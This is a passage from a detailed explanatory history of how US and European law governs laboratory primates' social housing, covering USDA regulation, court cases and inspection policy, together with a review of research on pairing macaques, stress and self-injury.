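The 1985 amendment required USDA to set "minimum requirements" for an environment that promotes primates' psychological well-being. USDA's 1991 regulation leaves much of the detail to a plan that each facility writes. Animal protection groups have argued ever since that such a plan can't be a minimum requirement, because the facility chooses what goes into it. USDA and the research institutions answer that the regulation does contain real requirements, and that more detailed ones would suit some primates badly.

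### The zoo visitor's lawsuit

Marc Jurnove, who had worked for animal rescue organisations for most of his adult life, repeatedly visited a game farm that caged primates apart from other primates and kept one cage of squirrel monkeys next to adult bears. In 1996 he and the Animal Legal Defense Fund sued USDA. Section 3.81 covers zoos and dealers as well as laboratories, so a ruling on their complaint would affect laboratory macaques too.

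A district court ruled for him that year. According to the appeal judge Williams in *Animal Leg Def Fund v. Glickman, Daniel* (2000), the court held that the regulation set no standards and left that task to veterinarians whom USDA did not control. It also held that USDA had a duty to require social housing, because the department had found that group housing generally promoted well-being more reliably than single housing. It ordered USDA to start writing new standards.

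On appeal, the judges first had to decide whether Jurnove could sue. A plaintiff in an American federal court must have "standing", meaning an injury of his own that the court could remedy. Jurnove's injury was the distress of seeing the animals in those conditions. In 1998 the full appeals court in Washington accepted this in *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Glickman*. Judge Wald wrote the opinion, and four judges dissented. The ruling helped people who visit zoos, but it was less useful for laboratory monkeys because few members of the public ever see them.

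In February 2000 three judges of the same court ruled for USDA on the main question. Williams found that the regulation did contain specific requirements on cage size, enrichment, restraint and animals needing special attention. Cage size counted towards psychological well-being because the members of Congress who negotiated the 1985 text had emphasised "adequate space". The court therefore did not have to decide whether a plan alone would have been enough.

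A minimum cage size does not ensure that a monkey has company, however, and on this point Jurnove could cite USDA's own 1989 proposal against the agency. The proposal would have required facilities to keep primates in compatible pairs, families or other groups "whenever possible", unless this endangered the animals or an approved experiment ruled it out. USDA had justified it by saying that scientists regarded social deprivation as psychologically debilitating.

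USDA dropped the requirement after hearing from scientists and research institutions. The American Psychological Association had pointed out that some primates live in troops of 50 to 100 or more, others in groups of 10 to 20, and others in pairs or almost alone. The University of Chicago warned that group housing could increase injuries and spread respiratory and intestinal disease, and blamed group housing for a recent outbreak of simian AIDS. It said that even animals in compatible groups threaten, chase and wound each other, and drive low-ranking animals away from food and shelter.

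Williams thought a flexible rule was reasonable given this conflicting evidence and the existence of more than 240 primate species. Courts then followed *Chevron* deference, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, but left in place earlier rulings that had relied on it. Williams also agreed with USDA that the regulation made social housing the "norm" by listing exceptions for aggressive, sick and incompatible animals.

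The number of species does not explain why USDA wrote no specific social rule for macaques, although the warning about fighting does apply to them. Williams added in a footnote that a social housing requirement would have needed exceptions so broad that it would hardly have differed from the existing rule. This is doubtful, because a requirement with exceptions forces a laboratory to give a reason whenever it cages a monkey alone. Section 3.81 does not clearly require a reason if the laboratory's own plan provides for single housing.

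### The 1999 draft policy

Williams conceded that parts of the regulation might be hard to enforce, but noted that USDA had begun to explain them in *Animal Welfare; Draft Policy on Environment Enhancement for Nonhuman Primates* (1999). The draft policy came from the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the part of USDA that inspects laboratories.

The draft grew out of a 1996 survey of APHIS inspectors. More than half said the criteria in facilities' plans were inadequate for judging whether a facility was meeting them, according to *Response Brief of Appellees* (Meyer and Garverman, 2023), written for groups that later sued USDA. Some inspectors wanted stricter guidance on group housing. APHIS also found that facilities did not necessarily understand how to write an adequate plan.

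APHIS still preferred a flexible regulation, so it proposed a guidance policy instead of new rules. A facility that followed the policy would be sure of complying with section 3.81. It could also write a different kind of plan, and ask USDA to approve it in writing if it wanted certainty. The policy covered infants' social needs, cage structure, foraging and objects to handle, but its most important part ranked ways to house social primates.

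The American Society of Primatologists set up a committee to study the draft and proposed a different ranking. The table compares the two.

| Housing | USDA's draft | Primatologists' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Social housing | Expected whenever possible | Plan explains when the facility uses it |
| Constant protected contact | Facility must justify it | Plan explains when the facility uses it |
| Touch at scheduled times | Facility must justify it | Plan explains when the facility uses it |
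| Single housing without touch | Facility must justify it and provide daily human company | Veterinarian or committee must grant an exemption |
| Isolation housing | Facility must justify it and provide daily human company | Veterinarian or committee must grant an exemption |

The draft allowed less than social housing for four reasons: the animal's health or well-being, a documented lack of compatible partners, the needs of an approved experiment, and assignment to a project that would soon end in the animal's death or departure, normally in under 60 days. Cleaning the cage or giving an injection would not count as human company.

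In its *Response to USDA Draft Policy on Environment Enhancement for Non-Human Primates*, the American Society of Primatologists agreed that laboratories must meet primates' social needs. Its main objection was that published research did not show full-time social housing to be better than protected contact or part-time company. In the wild, a low-ranking macaque can move away from a dominant one, but in a small cage it can't. The society also worried that inspectors who knew little about primate behaviour would apply the ranking rigidly, and suggested that USDA train a few specialists.

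It cited a 1998 study of rhesus macaques that researchers had infected with SIV, the monkey relative of HIV. Social housing was the strongest predictor of shorter survival. John Capitanio, who chaired the society's committee, co-wrote the study. He and his co-author suspected that the timing partly explained the result, because most groups had formed just before infection and included unfamiliar animals. The study is therefore good evidence against introducing monkeys to each other at the start of an experiment, but weaker evidence about monkeys that have already lived together for months.

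Cost was another objection. Constant touch could require hundreds of new or altered cages at a single facility, and giving each of 100 monkeys five minutes of human company a day would be a full-time job. Many of the monkeys might also carry infections that made close contact dangerous for staff. The society's members worked for institutions that USDA regulated, so they had an interest in lower costs, but they also knew what the work involved. They did not only ask for weaker rules. They also wanted companions of the same species where possible, and plans that covered orangutans and other "solitary" primates, which they thought had social needs too.

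USDA never adopted the policy. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, the Animal Welfare Institute and three individuals sued over that decision, and a district court dismissed the case. FindLaw's *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Veneman* (2006) records that an appeal panel revived it, holding that one plaintiff had standing and that a court could review USDA's withdrawal of the draft. A majority of the appeal court's active judges then voted to rehear the case. Before the court ruled again, the plaintiffs asked to drop the appeal, and the Ninth Circuit's *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Veneman* (2007) dismissed it permanently. The panel's opinion lost its force as precedent, and no appeal court decided whether USDA had a good reason for abandoning the policy.

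### The chimpanzee standards and the 2014 petition

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a different federal agency that funds much American medical research, then adopted the kind of specific standards that the critics wanted, though only for chimpanzees. The NIH had asked a working group how laboratories should keep the chimpanzees used in research it supported, and in June 2013 it accepted nine of the group's ten recommendations on the animals' environment. According to several that Meyer and Garverman quote, chimpanzees must be able to live in large, complex groups with several males and several females, "ideally consisting of at least 7 individuals". They should be able to climb at least 20 feet (6.1 metres), and their keepers must provide opportunities to forage and a varied diet that takes effort to obtain.

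These standards aim for an "ethologically appropriate" environment, which encourages the full range of an animal's natural behaviour. NIH-funded laboratories already had to comply with section 3.81, so NIH evidently thought chimpanzees needed more than the regulation guaranteed. But the word "ideally" makes the group of seven a target rather than a strict minimum.

In May 2014 four groups, including the Animal Legal Defense Fund and the New England Anti-Vivisection Society (now Rise for Animals), asked USDA to adopt standards for all research primates by modifying the chimpanzee rules for each species. They also asked for regulations on how to recognise and respond to psychological distress.

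A year later, USDA opened a consultation through the Federal Register with *Petition To Develop Specific Ethologically Appropriate Standards for Nonhuman Primates in Research* (2015). USDA asked what an ethologically appropriate environment was, how it differed between species, and whether USDA, the facility's veterinarian or both should judge it. It also invited data on costs and benefits.

The consultation drew 10,137 comments. Of these, 7,232 supported the petition, 63 opposed it and the rest did not address it. The count is a poor guide to expert opinion, because anyone could comment and animal protection groups had campaigned on the issue for years. In its comment, the Laboratory Primate Advocacy Group, one of the petitioners, objected to the regulation's reliance on "currently accepted professional standards". It said laboratories largely set those standards themselves and so had little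 incentive to improve them. Marc Bekoff, an animal behaviour researcher, argued that primates' needs were much more alike than different.

Bekoff's argument supports requiring company for all social primates, but not applying NIH's chimpanzee figures to other species. A group of seven with several adult males may suit chimpanzees, but the primatologists had warned in 1999 that captive macaque groups with several males succeed only if low-ranking males have enough space to keep their distance.

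USDA rejected the petition in October 2019, more than five years after receiving it. Elizabeth Goldentyer, the acting head of its animal care programme, wrote that the regulation already protected primates, and that its flexibility let facilities keep up with new science and let veterinarians tailor special attention to each animal. USDA had also held a symposium and published eight guidance documents on primate welfare.

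She argued that inspectors could enforce the regulation, pointing to 161 citations under section 3.81 between 2007 and 2015 and about 14 between 2016 and 2018. The rate fell from about 18 a year to about 5, which could mean better compliance or less thorough inspection. Her examples included poor records, missing or worn-out enrichment and failure to follow the plan. Inspectors had also cited facilities for neglecting primates that needed special attention, such as those that lived alone, could not see and hear others or showed distress. USDA could therefore enforce the regulation for some monkeys that lived alone, but special attention need not mean a companion, and the citations do not show how much company a plan must offer.

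### Limited inspections of accredited laboratories

Goldentyer's letter also said that inspectors examine "all areas of care and treatment", along with the animals, the buildings and the records. Eight months earlier, USDA had told its inspectors to stop doing such full inspections at many laboratories.

The Animal Welfare Act requires USDA to inspect every research facility at least once a year. In 2018 the department asked the public whether it should inspect facilities less often if a private body, such as the laboratory accreditor AAALAC, had certified them. According to the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Rise for Animals v. Gary Washington* (2025), most respondents on all sides wanted USDA to keep full responsibility, and in May 2018 the department announced that it would not set new criteria for relying on outside certification when deciding how often to inspect.

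In February 2019 the USDA introduced a related policy for laboratories with AAALAC accreditation. The inspector would look at only the animals, the facilities or the paperwork, and choose a different one at the next visit. This limited inspection would count as the annual inspection that the law requires. The USDA did not announce the policy publicly, which an email to staff called a "low-key approach".

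USDA wanted to reduce its inspectors' workload, make inspections more consistent and concentrate on facilities that posed greater risks to animals. An inspector who found enough violations had to switch to a full inspection, and a laboratory could ask for one. AAALAC also visits a laboratory before accrediting it, and its visitors apply the *Guide*, which is stricter about single housing than section 3.81.

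Critics object that research institutions provide most of AAALAC's money and make up its membership. Meyer and Garverman say that Congress considered relying on AAALAC in 1966 but rejected the idea, which one senator compared to having a fox watch a chicken coop. The plaintiffs also alleged that accredited facilities broke the Act more often than others. If so, the policy directs full inspections to the wrong facilities, but no court has tested the claim.

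The policy is a particular problem for monkeys that live alone, because an inspector has to both see the animal and read the plan or exemption that covers it to decide whether its housing is lawful. If she reviews only paperwork one year, she won't see that an exempt macaque has started biting itself, and when she inspects only animals, she isn't required to check whether anyone reviewed the exemption. An internal USDA document implied that up to four years could pass before an inspector saw any of a laboratory's animals.

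### The 2023 ruling

The petitioners sued over the rejection in July 2020, and USDA repeated to the court its description of full inspections. The petitioners then obtained the 2019 instructions through a freedom of information request and a second lawsuit. In March 2021 USDA told the court that this description needed correcting.

In March 2023, Judge Julie Rubin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled in *New England Anti-Vivisection Society v. Goldentyer* that the rejection was unlawful. She held that USDA had relied on "facts known by it to be false" and had not shown how it weighed any of the 10,137 comments. She also found that voluntary guidance did not show that the regulation was enforceable, and that citations from before 2019 did not show how well the new inspections worked.

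USDA argued that it had broad discretion over how to spend its limited resources, and that it needed to give only a brief explanation for rejecting a petition. It said it had reviewed every comment and did not have to answer each one. It also said the symposium and guidance were meant to help laboratories meet section 3.81, which was itself binding. Goldentyer said that in the letter she had meant to describe the inspection system as a whole, not every visit. Rubin refused to accept this later explanation as a defence of the original decision.

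Rubin sided with USDA on one point. The petitioners argued that USDA should have explained why it had not followed NIH, but she held that NIH's view was persuasive and that USDA had no duty to respond to it. She also wrote that she would have deferred to USDA if it had inspected as it claimed, weighed the comments and explained itself truthfully.

Rubin sent the petition back for a new decision but did not order USDA to write any standards. The department could lawfully reject it again if it gave better reasons. The ruling was therefore narrower than the plaintiffs made it sound. Rise for Animals told supporters in *We're Suing the USDA. Twice* (2024) that the court had agreed "that the USDA's regulations are insufficient".

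USDA appealed (No. 23-1556), arguing that Rubin had misunderstood the letter. In March 2024, Rise for Animals expected a hearing later that year. In July 2026, the Animal Legal Defense Fund's web page on the case, *Compelling the USDA to Protect Primates Used in Research*, still listed no outcome and described the regulations as last updated in 1991. It is therefore unclear whether USDA still has to reconsider the petition.

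Two months before Rubin's ruling, APHIS (2023) had asked for comments on enrichment standards for every animal the Act covers. The American Kennel Club (2023) noted that existing rules required enrichment only for primates and marine mammals, and that USDA was considering the needs of other species that live in groups. Such a notice does not commit USDA to proposing a rule.

Research organisations supported the aim but were wary of new duties. FASEB (2023), a federation of biological research societies, said that enrichment improves both welfare and research. It asked USDA to ensure that any new requirement brought concrete benefits without adding administrative or financial burdens, especially for small institutions. COGR (2023), which represents research universities, also wanted to protect animals while reducing unnecessary burdens. The request for concrete benefits is reasonable, but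 a rule could hardly require companions without adding some burden, since somebody has to introduce the animals and watch for fights.

### The 2025 decision on inspections

Rise for Animals and the Animal Legal Defense Fund had also challenged the limited inspections directly, in April 2022. To sue, they had to show an injury of their own, and they said it was a lack of information. The Act requires USDA to publish its inspection reports. They argued that it also requires annual inspections that find every violation, and that shorter inspections therefore deprived them of facts the public was entitled to see.

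USDA replied that the Act requires it to publish the reports but does not specify their contents. It also thought it implausible that the law required inspectors to observe and record every violation. Rubin dismissed the case in March 2024, and the Fourth Circuit upheld her decision on 22 July 2025. The judges held that the groups lacked standing because they were receiving the reports that USDA wrote and had no legal right to more thorough ones. The court did not decide whether a limited inspection satisfies the annual inspection requirement.

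The decision does not bind later courts in that region, so another plaintiff could bring a similar case. Jurnove was able to sue because he had seen the monkeys himself, whereas the groups challenging the laboratory inspections relied on inspectors' reports. Under the 2019 policy, an inspector could write a report without seeing any monkeys.

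## 1980s to 2026: experiments on whether a companion helps

Harlow's work on infants did not settle how much company an adult macaque needs. From the 1980s, researchers tested this more directly by moving adults from single cages into pairs.

### Moving adults into pairs

Baker, Bloomsmith and Oettinger ran one of the most detailed trials at two American primate centres, Tulane and Yerkes, and reported it in *Benefits of pair housing are consistent across a diverse population* (2012). They followed 46 female and 18 male rhesus macaques that had been living alone. They watched each monkey for four to eight hours in its single cage and took three blood samples. Then they introduced it to a partner of the same sex, waited at least four weeks and repeated the measurements.

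Abnormal behaviour fell by 54 per cent in the females and 18 per cent in the males. Signs of anxiety fell by 35 per cent in the females and 41 per cent in the males, and both sexes moved about more. The pairs were in friendly contact in about 12 per cent of the observations and showed aggression in no more than 0.5 per cent.

The researchers also looked for monkeys that did not benefit, but found no sign that the effect depended on sex, age, time already spent alone, a history of self-injury or rank within the pair. This is good evidence against the belief that males or low-ranking partners are better off alone. But the trial had only 18 males, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and the gap between 54 per cent and 18 per cent looks like a real difference.

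Every monkey went from living alone to living in a pair, and no comparison group stayed alone throughout, so some of the improvement may have come from the monkeys getting used to being watched. The second measurements were taken after the monkeys had lived together for at least four weeks, so they cover only successful pairs.

The monkeys' own choices are harder to dismiss. *Intermittent pair-housing, pair relationship qualities, and HPA activity* (Hannibal, Cassidy and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which adult rhesus macaques stayed in the same cage as their companions even though this left them less space. In another, tufted capuchins often chose a companion over food, even after several hours without eating.

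### Stress hormones, immunity and illness

Results from physical measures are less consistent. In the 2012 trial, 312 blood samples showed no difference in cortisol, a stress hormone, between single and paired monkeys. Hannibal and colleagues list several other blood studies that found no difference, and one faecal study that found more cortisol in monkeys living alone.

Timing may be part of the explanation. Cortisol in blood reflects the last few minutes, which may include the stress of being caught for the sample, while cortisol in faeces reflects days and cortisol in hair reflects months. *A Rhesus Monkey Model of Non-suicidal Self-Injury* (Novak and Meyer, 2021) reports that monkeys that injure themselves have an unusually weak cortisol response to capture but more cortisol in their hair than healthy monkeys. A low blood reading could therefore come from a calm monkey or from one that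 has been under stress for months.

Pair housing also gives a monkey far fewer companions than a troop would. Zijlmans, Meijer and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Housing Conditions on Cortisol and Body Fat Levels*, moved 32 female rhesus macaques from groups into pairs and found higher cortisol in the pairs. The move itself may explain some of the difference, since macaques permanently removed from a group take about three months to return to their physiological baseline.

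Companions seem to affect the immune system. Schapiro, Nehete and Perlman (2000), in *A comparison of cell-mediated immune responses in rhesus macaques*, compared monkeys living alone, in pairs and in groups. Immune responses were generally stronger in monkeys with companions, though not on every measure. *Social housing condition affects cell-mediated immune responses in adult rhesus macaques* (1997), by the same researchers, had reported that paired monkeys needed fewer treatments for diarrhoea than monkeys living alone or in groups.

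Another experiment moved 21 adult male macaques from large field cages, each holding 70 to 132 animals, into individual quarters for two weeks. About a month after returning home, the males made the same move with a juvenile companion. According to *The Type I interferon antiviral gene program is impaired by lockdown* (2021), the move impaired the activity of genes that help the body fight viruses, and having a juvenile to care for preserved it. However, the males had companions only on the second visit, when the quarters were no longer new.

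The evidence on actual infections conflicts. Collins (2019), in *Shared housing compared to living alone*, reports on a Johns Hopkins University comparison of 35 singly housed and 41 socially housed pigtail macaques. After infection with SIV, the monkeys living alone had more virus in their blood. The researchers worked from existing records, so the two groups may have differed in ways other than housing. The 1998 rhesus study that the American Society of Primatologists cited had linked social housing to shorter survival, perhaps because most of its groups were new.

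### Self-biting

Some macaques that live alone bite themselves, occasionally badly enough to need a veterinarian. In the colony described in *Self-injurious behavior in rhesus monkeys* (2003), 14 per cent of individually housed monkeys had a veterinary record of a self-inflicted wound. Novak and Meyer found that affected monkeys averaged about two serious wounds in five years but bit themselves every day. Biting seems to quickly lower a racing heart rate, and this relief may keep the habit going even after the monkey's housing improves.

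Most of the evidence on causes comes from colony records. *Stereotypic and self-injurious behavior in rhesus macaques* (Lutz, Well and Novak, 2003) assessed 362 monkeys living alone at the New England primate centre and found at least one abnormal behaviour in 321 of them, most often pacing. The risk was higher for monkeys that had grown up in a nursery, had been housed alone younger or for longer, or had had blood taken more often. *Risk factors for self-injurious behavior in captive rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Jorgensen, Kinsey and Novak, 1998) had found a similar pattern in 188 males living alone. The 14 per cent that bit themselves had been caged alone younger and for longer, and had changed cages more often.

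Age at separation seems to matter a great deal. In the records that Novak and Meyer review, monkeys that later injured themselves had left their social groups at an average age of 14 months, compared with 36 months for those that stayed healthy. The strongest risk factor was separation from the mother at birth followed by nursery rearing. In one study, nursery-reared monkeys with the disorder outnumbered mother-reared ones 14 to 1, but most nursery-reared monkeys never developed it. *Molecular Pathways, Neural Circuits and Emerging Therapies for Self-Injurious Behaviour*, a 2025 review, also lists the share of the first four years that a monkey spends alone as a risk factor.

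These records show that the risk of self-injury rises the longer a monkey lives alone, but not how much of the rise is due to lack of company. A monkey that has lived alone for years has often also been through more experiments, with more restraint and sedation. Monkeys that injure themselves are also more aggressive and less friendly than others, so they may spend longer alone because staff find it harder to give them a partner.

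Rommeck, Anderson and colleagues (2009), in *Risk Factors and Remediation of Self-Injurious and Self-Abuse Behavior in Rhesus Macaques*, compared 132 monkeys that abused themselves with 99 that did not. Using logistic regression, they estimated that the odds of self-abuse were about 30 times as high for monkeys raised indoors by their mothers as for those raised outdoors by their mothers. The odds for nursery-reared monkeys were 11 times those for monkeys raised indoors by their mothers. Ratios of odds exaggerate differences in probability, but the order of risk is clear.

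Rommeck and colleagues then tested whether monkeys that abused themselves did so less when they had a partner. Among monkeys raised indoors by their mothers, those in pairs abused themselves 90 per cent less than those living alone. Among nursery-reared monkeys, pairing made no detectable difference. Staff chose which monkeys to pair and may have picked the calmer ones, so the true effect of a companion is probably smaller than 90 per cent. The difference between the two groups still suggests that a partner in adulthood cannot always undo damage from infancy.

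Pacing may have a different cause. An abstract in the bibliography *Abnormal Behavior* reports that in pigtailed macaques, repetitive movement such as pacing increased with time in single housing but was unrelated to how the animals were reared.

Small treatment trials had encouraging results. Reinhardt (1999), in *Pair-housing overcomes self-biting behavior in macaques*, wrote that pairing "effectively cured" seven rhesus macaques of self-biting. Three improved at once and the other four over about two months. In another trial, vasectomised males injured themselves much less after moving in with females.

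Fontenot, Wilkes and Lynch (2006), in *Effects of Outdoor Housing on Self-Injurious and Stereotypic Behavior*, questioned such results because in some earlier work the monkeys that got companions had also moved outdoors, and nobody had separated the effects of the two changes. They moved 12 adult males into outdoor groups of four and another five into individual outdoor cages. All 17 had a history of wounding themselves and had lived alone indoors for at least four years. Self-biting fell in both sets of monkeys, and company brought no detectable extra reduction. Neither arrangement measurably reduced the number of wounds.

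The final comparison included only eight grouped males and five solitary ones, too few to show that company added nothing. The grouped males walked about and looked around more than they had indoors, while the solitary ones did not clearly change. Still, the trial is a good reason to doubt any study that changes a monkey's cage and its company together. *Risk factors for stereotypic behavior and self-biting in rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)* (Gottlieb, Capitanio and McCowan, 2013) used data on more than 4,000 monkeys and also found less self-biting for each year an animal had spent outdoors.

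### Protected contact and part-time pairing

Many experiments make it hard to keep two monkeys together all day. In *Comparing options for pair housing rhesus macaques using behavioral welfare measures*, Baker, Bloomsmith and colleagues (2014) tested two compromises, part-time pairing and protected contact, against full-time pairing. They observed 32 females and 16 males, first living alone and then in each of the three social conditions. The order of those conditions varied between pairs, which makes the design stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison.

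| Change from single housing | Full-time pairing | Part-time pairing | Protected contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour, females | Lower | Lower | Perhaps lower (a trend only) |
| Abnormal behaviour, males | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Signs of anxiety, both sexes | Lower | Lower | No clear change |

Part-time pairing did about as well as full-time pairing, and protected contact did worse than either. These results suggest that, for rhesus macaques, sharing a cage for part of the day is much closer to full-time companionship than touching a companion through mesh is. Yet the *Guide* and the 2026 survey count part-time pairing as single housing, as they do protected contact.

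The lack of change in the males' abnormal behaviour seems inconsistent with the 18 per cent fall in the 2012 trial, but both samples of males were small. The evidence that having a partner calms adult males is better than the evidence that it stops their abnormal behaviour.

Long-tailed macaques may benefit more than rhesus macaques from protected contact, in which a panel separates the partners. In *Pair housing for female longtailed and rhesus macaques in the laboratory* (2012), Baker, Crockett and colleagues observed 12 pairs of long-tailed females in Washington and 7 pairs of rhesus females at Tulane. Each pair lived first with the panel and then without it. The rhesus females showed significantly more abnormal behaviour and tension with the panel than without it. The long-tailed females showed no significant difference.

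Baker and Crockett's team concluded that laboratories need to weigh the drawbacks of protected contact for female rhesus macaques but not for female long-tailed macaques. Their sample of 19 pairs is small for that conclusion. The two species lived at different centres, so the buildings, staff or type of panel could have caused the contrast. Every pair also had protected contact first, and the monkeys might have relaxed over time whatever the housing. A significant result in one species but not the other does not by itself show that the species differ.

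Two larger or later sources support the finding on rhesus macaques. Gottlieb and colleagues found that pairs sharing a cage paced and made other repetitive movements less than monkeys living alone or separated by a grate. *Social housing status impacts rhesus monkeys' affective responding* (2022) describes a test in which monkeys had to reach past an object to take food. Those with a partner behind a grate reacted most strongly and took the food less often than monkeys with fuller contact. Monkeys living without a partner showed the opposite pattern. The researchers hypothesize that a grate may make monkeys anxious, while living alone may make them something closer to depressed.

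### Fights, failed pairs and separations

*Pair-housing rather than single-housing for laboratory rhesus macaques* (Reinhardt, 1994) describes moving 378 rhesus macaques from single cages into same-sex pairs. In the first year, 0.8 per cent were seriously injured because the partners did not get along. The usual argument against pairing is that macaques injure each other.

Reinhardt's method helps explain the low figure. Adults first lived next to each other without contact until one had clearly become dominant, and only then shared a cage. After a year, 88 per cent of 77 female pairs and 80 per cent of 20 male pairs were still compatible, according to another summary of his results. Adults paired with weaned infants did slightly better, at 92 per cent or more. So about one adult pair in eight broke down, but hardly any with serious wounds. Reinhardt worked for the Animal Welfare Institute,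 which campaigned for pairing. Laboratories with less careful staff might also do worse.

Success rates vary with species as well as method. *Factors That Determine Successful Social Housing of African Green Monkeys* (2024) reports success rates of over 90 per cent for females in full contact and almost 70 per cent for males. Some pairs that could not share a cage lived peacefully as neighbours with protected contact.

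Groups of adults are riskier than pairs. When Fontenot and colleagues put 12 males into three groups, they had to remove two within three days because of fighting. They removed a third after two weeks with damaged teeth, which it may have broken by banging its own head. A review by Reinhardt and colleagues found that previously single-caged adults faced less risk of injury and illness in permanent pairs than in permanent groups. Juveniles could join groups without undue risk.

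Before housing two monkeys together, staff try to predict whether they will get along. According to *Video Conference Technology as a Tool for Pair Introduction in Rhesus Macaques* (2022), studies have linked compatibility to the partners' weight, age, temperament and previous experience. The monkeys usually first spend some time separated by a mesh or clear panel. Most facilities then check that neither monkey wounds the other or takes all the food, and look for signals that settle which one is dominant.

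These signs are reasonably useful for preventing bloodshed but less useful for judging whether two monkeys will do well together. Hannibal and colleagues studied females that had all lived with their partners for at least three months without persistent fighting. An observer still rated some relationships as tense, and one very tense pair had to be separated during the study. Those two females had known each other in a large outdoor group, so familiarity did not guarantee compatibility either.

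The main aim of that study was to measure the effects of separating partners every night. For part of a five-week period, twenty females lived with their partners around the clock, apart from short breaks for feeding and urine collection. For another part, they had about six hours together each day. Nightly separation made little difference to cortisol in relaxed pairs, but in tense pairs cortisol was 1.5 to 3 times as high during the weeks of separation. Hannibal and colleagues think the tense partners may have had to renegotiate their relationship each morning. They recommend keeping tense pairs together continuously, or at least separating them at night with a grate that they can touch through.

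This does not contradict the 2014 comparison, in which part-time pairing worked well. That comparison measured average behaviour, which can look good even if nightly separation is stressful for a minority of pairs. Separations can do more harm when they are longer or permanent. Adolescent rhesus macaques showed more abnormal and depressive behaviour when experimenters separated them from companions for four days, and the effect grew with repetition. In the records of more than 4,000 monkeys, each pair separation predicted more self-biting. Some of those separations probably followed fights, so the records can't show that losing a partner caused the self-biting.

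### Substitutes for a companion

Laboratories could avoid all these risks if a dummy, a mirror or a screen could replace a living companion. The most encouraging result comes from infant rhesus macaques that researchers moved into a strange cage for an hour. Those with the artificial mother they had grown up with had less cortisol in their blood than those left alone. *Psychological Stress, Its Reduction, and Long-Term Consequences*, a review, describes this as the first published evidence that a companion could dampen a monkey's hormonal response to stress. A dummy can therefore comfort an infant that is already attached to it, but, as Harlow and Suomi had found, it cannot teach the infant how to behave with other monkeys. Living companions do not always reduce stress either, since some friendly companions in squirrel monkey troops had no calming effect.

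For adults, most substitutes for a companion have been objects. Schapiro (2002), in *Effects of social manipulations and environmental enrichment on behavior*, found that toys, climbing structures, foraging devices and videotapes increased the time monkeys spent on normal activities but did not affect their immune responses. Social housing increased normal activity too, and it also reduced abnormal behaviour and changed several immune measures.

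Rommeck and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about self-abuse. Their monkeys paced and rocked less while using mirrors, chew toys, coconuts or puzzle feeders, but abused themselves just as much. The analysis grouped mirrors with the other objects, so it cannot show whether a reflection has any value as company.

Video lets a monkey see other monkeys but not interact with them. Lutz, Marinus and Chase (2003), in *Self-injurious behavior in male rhesus macaques does not reflect externally directed aggression*, played males tapes of other monkeys, of scenery and of a blank screen. The tapes of monkeys made the males more aggressive, so they were plainly reacting to the images as monkeys. Their cortisol and self-biting did not change, so the tapes gave them no measurable comfort. More recently, researchers have tried live video calls between future cage-mates to prepare them for a real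 introduction.

For monkeys that already injure themselves, human company is a doubtful substitute for another monkey. Reinhardt's seven self-biters predictably bit themselves when staff were present. Novak and Meyer cite a baboon whose keepers had accidentally encouraged its self-injury by paying attention to it. Training with rewards might be more useful because it gives the animal some control over what happens to it, but in 2009 Rommeck and colleagues found no research on whether such training reduced abnormal behaviour.

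### Whether the 1985 amendment reduced self-harm

If the 1985 amendment led laboratories to house more primates with companions, and companions reduce self-harm, self-harm should have become less common. Balcombe, Ferdowsian and Durham (2011), in *Self-Harm in Laboratory-Housed Primates*, tried to test this by comparing published rates from before and after the amendment. They found 139 studies that reported primates harming themselves, but only nine contained enough data to estimate a rate, too few for a proper statistical comparison.

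Calculating a rate of self-harm requires counting the monkeys that could have harmed themselves as well as those that did. Rommeck and colleagues gathered self-abusers and then added other monkeys for comparison, so the 57 per cent of their sample that abused themselves does not show how common self-abuse was in the colony. Definitions also vary. One researcher may count every bite, while another counts only wounds that a veterinarian treated.

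Balcombe and colleagues concluded that nobody could properly assess the amendment's effect on primates' well-being because record keeping was inadequate. They did not show that the amendment had failed. Section 3.81 did not require laboratories to report how many of their monkeys injured themselves.

Novak and Meyer later reported that early reviews of health records at three large facilities found that 11 to 15 per cent of monkeys had injured themselves at some point, and that changes in colony management had since reduced this to between 1 and 5 per cent. The decline is encouraging, but it is not a comparison of the years before and after the amendment, because one of the early estimates appears to come from the New England colony that Lutz and colleagues described in 2003, twelve years after the regulation took effect. The figures also do not separate the effect of companions from that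 of other improvements, such as less nursery rearing.

Killing self-injuring animals early could also lower the count. Horton (2026), in *Euthanasia of a macaque with self-injurious behavior in a visual neuroscience laboratory*, describes a healthy five-year-old macaque that a laboratory killed 11 days after it began to injure itself. The episodes were mild and took up about 0.5 per cent of its time. Horton suggests that laboratories consider euthanasia only when the injury is at least moderate.

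To find out whether the amendment worked, researchers would have needed yearly counts of self-harm from the same facilities, starting before 1985 and using one definition. They would also have needed records for every monkey in the colony, covering its age, its rearing and housing history, and the reason for any early death. They could then have compared laboratories that began pairing early with those that began late, and separated the effect of a companion from other changes in those years.

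## 1986 to 2026: social housing becomes the default in Europe and beyond

The United States has kept its 1991 regulation, which does not expressly require laboratories to give a monkey a companion. European governments started with a weaker standard in 1986 but had agreed on a stronger one by 2010.

### From advice to duty

The first European step was the *European Convention for the Protection of Vertebrate Animals* (1986), a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. Countries that joined the treaty had to give laboratory animals suitable accommodation and limit "as far as practicable" any restriction on their physiological and behavioural needs. This binding duty did not mention companions.

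The treaty mentioned companions only in Appendix A, a set of guidelines that its drafters described as "not mandatory". They wrote "should" throughout, even about food and water. For primates, the appendix said that compatible animals "may be kept two to a cage", which is closer to permission than to a recommendation. It added that if pairing was impossible, the monkeys should be able to see one another, but staff should also be able to block the view.

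In November 1986 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted its own law, the Council of the European Communities' *EU Directive on Protection Of Animals Used For Research* (1986). A directive sets a result that member states must achieve through their own national laws. This one tightened the general duty by requiring states to limit restrictions on animals' needs to "the absolute minimum". But states only had to "pay regard to" guidelines based on the treaty's appendix, so a government had to consider the advice on companions but could decide against it.

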